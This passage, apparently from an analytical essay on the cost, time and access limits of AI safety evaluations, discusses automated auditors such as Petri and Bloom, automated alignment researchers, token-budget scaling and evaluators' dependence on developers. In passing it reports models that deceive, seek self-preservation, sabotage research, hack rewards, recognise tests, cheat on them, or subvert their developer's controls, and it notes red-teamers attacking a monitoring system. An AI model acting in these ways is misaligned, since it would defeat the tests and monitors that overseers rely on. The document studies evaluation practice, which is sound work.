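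In Petri, an auditor model plays the administrator, invents the files and tools, and talks to the target, the model under test. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the target deceives the user or tries to preserve itself. In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds and five different auditors, producing 555 transcripts per model. Building one experiment by hand had originally taken more than an afternoon. Rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes, although by then the researchers already knew what they wanted.

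Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a known behaviour occurs. One agent reads a description of the behaviour and explains what to look for. Another devises scenarios, a third acts them out with the target model, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues made suites of 100 conversations for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran each suite three times on each of 16 models, for a total of 19,200 conversations. They designed, refined and generated the suites in a few days.

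People still have to decide what to test. Bloom's users describe the behaviour and read sample conversations, then adjust the settings until the test captures what they mean. Petri's users write the seeds, because Anthropic found that models in 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Anthropic also recommended that researchers read a sample of the transcripts to check the judge, and warned that Petri was no substitute for careful human review.

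The need for this checking is an important objection. When an auditor finds nothing, the model might be safe, or the auditor might be bad at finding problems. Evaluators need evidence about the auditor before they can use its evidence about the model.

Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or doing poor work on safety research, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. The team also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. Anthropic reports 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison favours Claude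 because the team had refined the judging instructions by studying Claude's mistakes.

These results are encouraging for conspicuous behaviour, but a model instructed to flatter people has no reason to hide the flattery. The results also depend on the auditor. In a test of a model that was supposed to become increasingly peppy during a conversation, GPT-5 found a one-point difference between the altered and ordinary models, while other auditors found a difference of about six points.

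An auditor that worked on the last model may also fail on the next. Models increasingly recognised tests, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new seeds, rewrote the old ones by hand and used a classifier to reject implausible messages from the auditor. The more realistic scenarios hid the temptations so well that some models didn't notice them. More recently, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* has made it possible to audit a model inside the coding software its customers use, with the real system prompt and tools.

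Supporters of automation can reply that evaluators can share this maintenance too. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic has now handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls it. When Meridian Labs improves the auditor, every user gets the improvement. Evaluators can also reuse the instructions for the ten odd behaviours on a new model, and software can run most of that check. People then only need to read enough transcripts to confirm that the auditor and judge still perform well. They must repeat this work for each model, but it takes far less effort than writing and grading every test by hand.

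### AI models as alignment researchers

Automation can reduce the cost of repairing a model as well as testing it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an open-source agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a larger study, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking, to fix in small open models.

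For each problem, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, for example to make sure it didn't use benchmark data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read and build on one another's findings.

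The score is the percentage by which a method narrows the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. If a model starts at 40% and reaches 70%, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen.

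The labour was cheap, at about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the problems, so a researcher who used the full eight hours cost $1,200. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

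Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The researchers couldn't test and revise their idea before submitting it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer conclusion is that agents can search through many possible methods more cheaply than any human team could.

People chose the ten problems and the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers for each benchmark before accepting it. Chen and colleagues note that this selection has to be repeated for more capable models, as old tasks become too easy. The agents also can't work on a failure that nobody has a test for yet.

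The repairs also had side effects. The study rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but its tests were too small to detect a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but a fall on all ten is hard to attribute to chance. In Leike's terms, the agents may have reduced the development tax partly by increasing the performance tax.

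In a smaller experiment with a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this early version scored 65% for alignment on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two versions may differ much more in other respects.

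Cheap repairs strengthen the case that alignment methods will become commodities. They do less to reduce the cost of gathering evidence, because every repair changes the model, and somebody has to test the changed model. Chen and colleagues could try so many methods because each one took only minutes to score. If scoring had required a study with human participants, testing would have taken nearly all the time and money.

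### What a strong auditor costs

The best judges are often frontier models, so evaluators who automate their work often have to pay frontier prices. On PaperBench, grading one paper costs $66 with o3-mini as the judge but about $830 with o1. For all 20 papers, that is $1,320 or $16,600. The agent's own work costs about $8,000, so grading it with o1 would cost about twice as much.

The cost is much lower for conversations. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic produced 362 transcripts per model and had three AI judges score each one, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. Suppose a transcript has 30,000 tokens and a judge writes 2,000 tokens about it. At the prices Hugging Face gives for Claude Opus 4.1, $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, each score would cost 60 cents and the full set about $650. Paying a researcher $150 an hour to spend an hour on each transcript would cost $54,300.

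Evaluators can reduce the cost further by using a cheap judge to sort the transcripts and a strong one to review those that look suspicious. This works only if the cheap judge rarely misses a serious case. The low correlations for o4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B suggest that choosing a judge by price is risky, but GPT-5 also did poorly, so a frontier model isn't automatically a good judge either.

At the same prices, automation might make red-teaming much cheaper. Eighteen person-weeks of expert work, at 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, cost $108,000, while the same number of hours from an agent at $4 an hour would cost $2,880. An agent that attacks continuously might well cost more per hour than one that spends part of its time waiting for a model to train, but even at ten times the price, it would cost less than a third as much as the experts. This would be a real saving only if the agent's failure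 to break a model were as informative as an expert's. Evaluators could check this in the way Kaur recommends for human red-teamers.

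## The third view: the bill is small, and time and access are scarcer than money

On the third view, developers could easily pay for far more testing than they do. Whether a round of red-teaming costs $108,000 or $2,880 makes little difference to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training one model. Evaluators are short of time with a model before it goes into use and of access to the model and the company, both of which developers control.

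### What a round of tests costs

The best public price list is the one Hugging Face published in April 2026. Most of its entries are tests of general ability rather than danger, but the prices are a reasonable guide because tests of dangerous capabilities also give agents long tasks. The last column shows each price multiplied by eight, the number of repeats Hugging Face uses for a reliable result.

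| Test | What one evaluation covers | One run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 scientific tasks | up to $77 | up to $616 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | up to $1,600 | up to $12,800 |
| GAIA | A set of tasks for general assistants | up to $2,829 | up to $22,632 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | about $44,000 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to reproduce | about $9,500 | about $76,000 |
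| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks | about $40,000 | about $320,000 |

The last row covers nine models, so a single pass costs about $4,400 per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that 242 runs on the leaderboard, which had grown by then, cost about $46,000 in total. Each run tested one agent on one benchmark. The median cost of testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks was roughly $800.

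Some of the high prices also come from poor choices of harness. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports that setting models to reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most runs.

### The bill beside the cost of a model

If a developer runs ten $10,000 tests eight times each, the bill is $800,000. Hugging Face says evaluation still looks like a "rounding error" beside training costs of $50 million to $100 million, and $800,000 is only 0.8% to 1.6% of those costs.

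Training the largest models now costs much more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it is based on vague public statements by xAI. If it is about right, the ten tests would have cost 0.16% of what xAI spent on training.

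Even this comparison leaves out most of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer with that budget could run the ten tests on four models a year for 0.06% of it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. At that rate, it spends $800,000 in less than 11 minutes.

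The European Union's AI Act prompted an earlier estimate that includes staff. In December 2023, while the law was still under negotiation, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated what the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version on the table, would add to the cost of a general-purpose model. The estimate has three parts:

- The developer's own evaluations need five extra staff for three months, at a cost of €362,500. For the largest models the work takes just over five months and costs €644,042.
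- External evaluations cost from €101,162 to €410,201, depending on the size of the model.
- Technical documentation and a quality management system cost €360,000, whatever the size.

The total comes to 1.34% of the investment in the smallest models considered, 0.22% for GPT-4 and 0.07% for a model larger than any that existed at the time. The share falls as models get larger because The Future Society assumed that a tenfold increase in training computation would lengthen the developer's own evaluations by only a third, which may be too little.

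The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules and called its assumptions conservative. Some were, such as the assumption that everyone earns a San Francisco salary. Others make the share look smaller. The estimate excludes the red-teaming that developers already did, and the investment includes the full price of chips that a developer can use again for its next model.

The allowance for external evaluators also looks low today. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. At the €424,906 a year that The Future Society assumed for a research scientist, their time would cost about €850,000, more than twice The Future Society's highest figure for external evaluation. OpenAI has agreed to admit four teams, including this one, but four teams of that size would still cost €3.4 million, less than 1%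 of The Future Society's figure for GPT-4.

### What the $800,000 leaves out

The ten tests in the example already exist, and the $800,000 pays only for running them. A fuller bill has to include people and new tests, but few prices for these are public.

New cybersecurity tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company dismissed the problem and told him its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

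Some tests also need a human score for comparison. For RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. At $150 an hour, their time would cost at most $85,200.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing tests | 10 tests at $10,000, eight runs each | $800,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 kinds of harm at $108,000 each | $1,080,000 |
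| Unpublished software flaws | 10 at the higher price | $1,000,000 |
| Human scores for comparison | 71 attempts at eight hours | $85,000 |
| Extra evaluation staff | 5 people for three months | about $400,000 |
| Total | | about $3.4 million |

This total is 0.7% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. It is probably too high for a typical model, since developers can reuse the human scores, but it doesn't include an uplift study with human participants. If such a study cost $10 million (an invented figure), the total would rise to $13.4 million, or 2.7% of the training cost.

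The conclusion is much weaker for small developers. Olmo 3's largest reasoning model cost about $2.75 million to train, so the ten tests alone would add 29%, and the whole $3.4 million would more than double the cost. The conclusion is also weaker for small updates, because repeating Olmo 3's post-training would cost at most $440,000, about half the price of the ten tests.

The cost also depends on the standard of proof. The first view's most demanding programme, with a bound of 1 in a million, would cost $220 million a year. That is about half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on computation in a year, but more than the $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent on research computation over the four quarters that Denain and Wu examined.

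### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, testers told Axios about limits that a larger budget wouldn't remove. Some had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks in the past. Researchers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap.

Complaints about time go back to at least April 2025, when The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised a Financial Times report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for a later model, o3. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

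Automation saves time when a test can run in parallel. Kapoor and Stroebl's software spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines and cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. But the machines all have to query the model, and a rate limit slows them down no matter how many there are.

The leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens for 21,730 runs, or about 115,000 tokens a run. At that rate, the 30,000 clean runs needed for a 1-in-10,000 bound would use about 3.5 billion tokens. If the developer allows evaluators a million tokens a minute (another invented figure), the runs take 2.4 days, so evaluators can test for two kinds of harm in a five-day window. Testing for ten would take 24 days, even for an evaluator with ten times the money.

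Human work is also hard to speed up. The two red-teamers who attacked OpenAI's monitoring system took three weeks. If an evaluator could find enough experts, it could hire ten pairs to work at the same time, but after five days none of them would understand the system as well as the original pair did in their third week.

### What two weeks cost

Developers have a reason to keep testing short, since a leading model may soon be overtaken. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

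Suppose a developer has a model that would lead its rivals' models for seven weeks, and holds it back for two weeks of testing. If the rivals keep to their own schedules, the lead lasts only five weeks, a loss of 29%. If they also wait two weeks, the lead starts later but still lasts seven weeks. How much of its lead a developer loses to careful testing therefore depends heavily on what its rivals do.

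The seven-week figure probably overstates the pressure, because it describes models rather than companies, and a company that replaces its own best model hasn't lost its lead. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a higher score than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out exactly seven weeks earlier.

Developers don't publish what a week of having the leading model is worth to them. If it is worth just $400,000, a two-week delay costs as much as the ten tests. Wasted computation could cost far more. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends about $1.5 billion on computation in two weeks. Most of Anthropic's chips would stay in use during a delay, because customers would keep using the older models and researchers would have other experiments to run. But if the delay wasted only 1% of the computation, it would cost $15 million, more than four times the whole $3.4 million bill.

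The evaluator's invoice is small, but a developer that has to wait for the results loses much more money to the delay. In the first section's example, a delay that wasted $15 million would raise E, the cost of testing each model, from $5 million to $20 million. The third view then seems more compatible with the first, since the delay may recur with every model. The second view's tools would be most valuable where they save days.

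Large developers can survive a delay when they consider it necessary. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, or about $1.5 billion every 11 days, though much of that computation also serves customers.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law requiring a minimum testing period before a developer may use a new model, even inside the company. The developer would file a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and for the next 10 days could use that version only for safety testing. Legislators might later extend the wait to 90 days, nearly twice the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. Developers under the same law would all have to wait, so none could get ahead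 of the others by skipping tests. But they would lose the new model's help with their research during the wait, and a developer outside the law's reach would gain time on all of them.

The proposal lets training continue during the wait. Evaluators can also save time by starting before the model is finished. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for early testing because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. However, evidence about an unfinished version may not apply to the final one. A former OpenAI employee criticised the company in 2025 for testing unfinished versions, and OpenAI replied that they were almost identical to the models it released.

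### Access that money doesn't buy

Evaluators can test an unfinished model only if the developer gives them access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because outside testing depends on companies volunteering access to their private models, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows, limited access and even expensive benchmarks to this dependence.

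Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and other internal data, and let it interview researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could not have reached that finding by testing models through an ordinary customer account. Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up.

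Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice an attempt. Apollo negotiated the right to describe publicly the limits of its access. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

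Less than three weeks after Apollo announced the pilot, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, in which case six people's work for four months could end without an answer for a reason unrelated to their budget.

Besides more time and access, evaluators need to know how to interpret what they find. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the exact settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents. Chan adds that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being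 tested. Solving these problems takes research, which needs money as well as access.

### Who can't afford a rounding error

Money is a serious obstacle for many people outside the large companies. Hugging Face says academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of budget before they reach a technical limit. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost a university $171,000. That is 0.03% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, but few university groups can spend that much on one comparison. They could still run the eight leaderboard benchmarks, which cost around $800 for a typical agent.

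A developer could remove most of this obstacle at very little cost by giving evaluators free use of its models, as companies already do for METR. The evaluator would then depend on the developer for computation as well as access. A university without such an arrangement usually has to pay the same prices as any other customer and wait until the model is on sale, when its results come too late to affect the release.

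## Does testing cost more as models become more capable?

The $3.4 million estimate is for one model in 2026. If the cost doubles with every release, even a large developer will soon notice it. If it stays flat while training gets more expensive, it will become even easier to ignore. Testing could become more expensive for four reasons: longer tasks use more computation, the newest models are often the most expensive to run, harder tests take more work to write, and it is difficult to get trustworthy results from stronger models.

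### Longer tasks use more computation

A cap on tokens can make an agent fail a task that it would otherwise complete. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, using 398 tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and other expert subjects. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 23,880 attempts, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and was told whether each answer was correct in only half of the attempts.

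The larger budgets raised scores substantially on some benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the study used only 12 of them. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions.

AISI had already collected similar data on cybersecurity. In one set of 71 tasks, an agent must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. All ten models tested on the set were still improving at 50 million. A longer exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human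 expert an estimated 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Testing with a small token budget can also understate a model's time horizon. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that takes a person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on a task that takes a person about 14 hours.

Models also appear to improve faster when they are tested with more tokens. AISI had earlier estimated, from tests at 2.5 million tokens, that the cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

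AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each further gain therefore takes a much larger increase in tokens. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On the same trend, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

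*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains this trend by looking at tasks one at a time. A model needs a fairly consistent number of tokens for a given task, so a larger budget helps mainly by allowing the model to complete another group of tasks. This makes it hard to save money with short attempts. If a task takes roughly 30 million tokens, thirty attempts of 1 million each will probably all fail.

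McFadyen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Splitting the full budget into ten separate attempts raised the average score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, it raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and it lowered the score for three of the newest models. Long attempts also take more time. Evaluators can run many attempts at once on separate machines, but adding machines doesn't make a single attempt finish sooner, because each step depends on the one before.

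### How fast the token bill could grow

To estimate the growth in cost, an evaluator needs to know how many more tokens a longer task takes. AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks with the time a skilled person would need. It describes the relationship as a power law:

**tokens = c × (human time)^k**

Here c is a constant, and AISI puts the exponent k at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent ten times as many tokens if k is 1, and about five times as many if k is 0.7.

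AISI's examples don't fit these exponents. AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and week-long work takes billions. Between a minute and an hour, human time grows 60-fold and tokens grow about 1,000-fold, so k is ln 1,000 / ln 60, or about 1.7. Between an hour and a 40-hour week, k is about 1.9. AISI may have fitted human time as a power of tokens instead of the reverse, but k would then be between 1.0 and 1.4, which is still too low to match the examples. The exponent remains uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues' technical paper doesn't contain this fit and AISI lists the work behind it as forthcoming.

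The horizon figures also suggest a high k, of about 1.5, because a budget 20 times larger made the horizon seven times longer. The horizon is a stricter measure, since it requires success 80% of the time rather than a single low-budget success.

Other researchers have found values of k both above and below 1. In *Think Fast* (2026), which tests models that must answer without written reasoning, a horizon ten times longer in human time corresponds to about 15 times as many reasoning tokens from OpenAI's o3-mini, which makes k about 1.18. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives a k of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles.

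The time a person needs for a task is also a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares agents' token use on 500 software problems with experts' estimates of how long each would take a person. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, for which 1 is perfect agreement) was only 0.32. About 11% of the problems rated at more than an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. A power law might therefore predict the cost of a large test suite reasonably well but be badly wrong about any one test.

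If horizons double every four months, a little faster than AISI's earlier estimate, they become eight times longer in a year. The tokens needed to test a model at its horizon then grow by a factor of 8^k over that year.

However, newer models need fewer tokens for the same work. McFadyen and colleagues looked for this reduction on six benchmarks and found it on four. It was largest for cyber tasks. Their regression implies that, on the 27 cyber tasks every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer output tokens than one released a year earlier. On the other three benchmarks that showed a reduction, it was between about 20% and 40%. The last column of the table applies the largest reduction.

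| Basis for the exponent | k | Yearly growth in tokens | Growth if each task also takes 60% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Euler puzzles | 0.64 | 3.8 times | 1.5 times |
| AISI's fit, lower end | 0.7 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| AISI's fit, upper end | 1.0 | 8 times | 3.2 times |
| *Think Fast* | 1.18 | 11.5 times | 4.6 times |
| AISI's fit, if reversed | 1.4 | 19 times | 7.7 times |
| AISI's examples | 1.7 | 34 times | 14 times |

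The last column is probably too optimistic. AISI used the cheapest run by any model, and only recent, more efficient models can complete the longest tasks, so AISI's k may already include some of the saving.

Every row still shows growth, but from a low base. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's average cost per run was around $10, and every run cost less than $60. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues describe has 107 tasks with five runs each, so at $10 a run it costs $5,350 per model. If token use grows eightfold in a year and the price per token stays the same, the evaluation will then cost about $43,000. Even if token use grows 34-fold, it will cost about $182,000, or 0.04% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

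Growth in the cost per run matters much more for evidence about rare failures. Bounding a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure. Those runs cost $55,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, but $300,000 at AISI's $10 a run. After a year of eightfold growth, the $300,000 would become $2.4 million. A developer that tested four models a year for ten kinds of harm would then pay $96 million annually.

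The assumption of steady doubling is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts based on the years when models were improving within the easier range may overestimate how fast horizons, and the cost of testing them, will grow.

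### Where a bigger budget hardly helps

More computation barely improves scores on some benchmarks. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench stopped improving within the benchmark's usual limit of 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens, and nearly doubling that limit also added 0.3 points.

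AISI suggests that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. An agent that gives medical advice has no similar way to check its advice. Evaluators could therefore spend little on tests of knowledge, such as questions about dangerous chemicals, and put most of their money into tests of cyberattacks and AI research, where the agent gets feedback.

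Even in these areas, returns diminish. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes experiments with four commercial coding agents on 14 open-ended problems. Each agent had five sessions per problem, with a target of 100 million tokens per session, for a total of 28 billion tokens. The agents kept improving, but each further gain took at least as large a percentage increase in tokens as the last. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) similarly assumes that performance rises with spending along a curve. METR draws the curve for agents as flattening sooner than the one for people, but adds that this could change.

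The cost of testing may already be rising. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared models from different periods. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period, but that this number has grown over time. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that the token budget at which the last model's performance levelled off will be enough for the next one.

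A better way to save money would be to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Jorgensen and colleagues used 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, to tell successive generations of models apart, whereas the full evaluation takes 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Short runs like these could help evaluators decide which models need a full evaluation. But Jorgensen and colleagues also found that new models solve new tasks in ways that are hard to predict, and those tasks matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing the computation they use.

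### Falling prices help with yesterday's abilities

Computation gets cheaper, which should offset some of this growth. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), a talk given in May 2025, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. If reaching a certain score takes $10,000 of computation today, a later model might reach it for between about $11 and $1,100 in a year.

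These figures describe a fixed level of ability, but evaluators need to test a new level. Developers can charge more for a better model, which can also make use of a larger budget. Cottier thought that thorough and timely testing at the frontier could cost millions of dollars a year, even as older abilities became very cheap. If token use grows eightfold in a year, the price per token at the frontier would have to fall by 87.5% to keep the bill flat. With 34-fold growth, it would have to fall by 97%.

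The price per token can also mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran attacking and defending security agents under a dollar limit and tracked the cost of each success. On one defensive test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score and used about a tenth as many tokens as the runs with DeepSeek's models. With that difference in token use, a model priced ten times higher per token would have cost about the same to test.

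Because prices are falling, an attacker who can't afford a dangerous ability this year may easily afford it next year. Cottier argues that expensive tests are worth paying for now because they give warning of what many more people will soon be able to do. If a frontier model can carry out an attack for $9,000, the same attack will cost $1,000 a year later, even with the slowest decline in his range. Evaluators who wait until the test is cheap will get their answer at about the same time as attackers get the ability.

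### Tests that are hard enough

A larger budget is useful only if the test contains tasks long enough to need it. If AISI's 14-hour horizon became eight times longer, it would reach 112 hours, or almost three working weeks. To measure that horizon, evaluators would need even longer tasks, and they would need to know how long each one takes a skilled person.

Measuring how long people take to do tasks gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. Suppose three experts each attempt 20 tasks at $150 an hour. Their work costs $126,000 if each task takes 14 hours, and about $1 million if each takes 112 hours. This cost grows in proportion to the horizon, and experts' wages, unlike the price of computation, aren't likely to fall. Evaluators can estimate the times instead, as they did for The Last Ones, but any error in the estimates then causes an error in the horizon.

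Some long tasks are much cheaper to make. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Many programs that took people weeks or months to write already exist, and the original shows what the copy should do. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. At AISI's average of $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, an attempt using 1 billion tokens would cost at least $200, far less than an engineer's wages for weeks of work. However, a model may have seen a public program's code in training, which would make the test less reliable.

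Private material for dangerous tasks is the most expensive. At the higher of Canal's prices, ten unpublished software flaws cost $1 million. Using them to test four models would bring the cost to $250,000 per model. But the flaws are a good test of a model's ability to find them only while they stay secret. If somebody published them after the first evaluation, later models could learn about them in training, and the whole $1 million would have been spent on testing one model.

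Evaluators must also check that a hard task is really hard. No agent can pass a task with broken instructions or a faulty scoring program, so it gets the same scores as a task that is too hard for all of them. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), researchers audited command-line tasks to separate the faulty ones from the hard ones. Among tasks that agents had solved at least once, the successful run with the fewest output tokens used a median of 24,829 for tasks the researchers judged likely to be genuinely hard and 12,388 for the others. These checks are mostly a one-off cost, but developers must pay it again whenever models become too capable for the test.

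### Results that evaluators can trust

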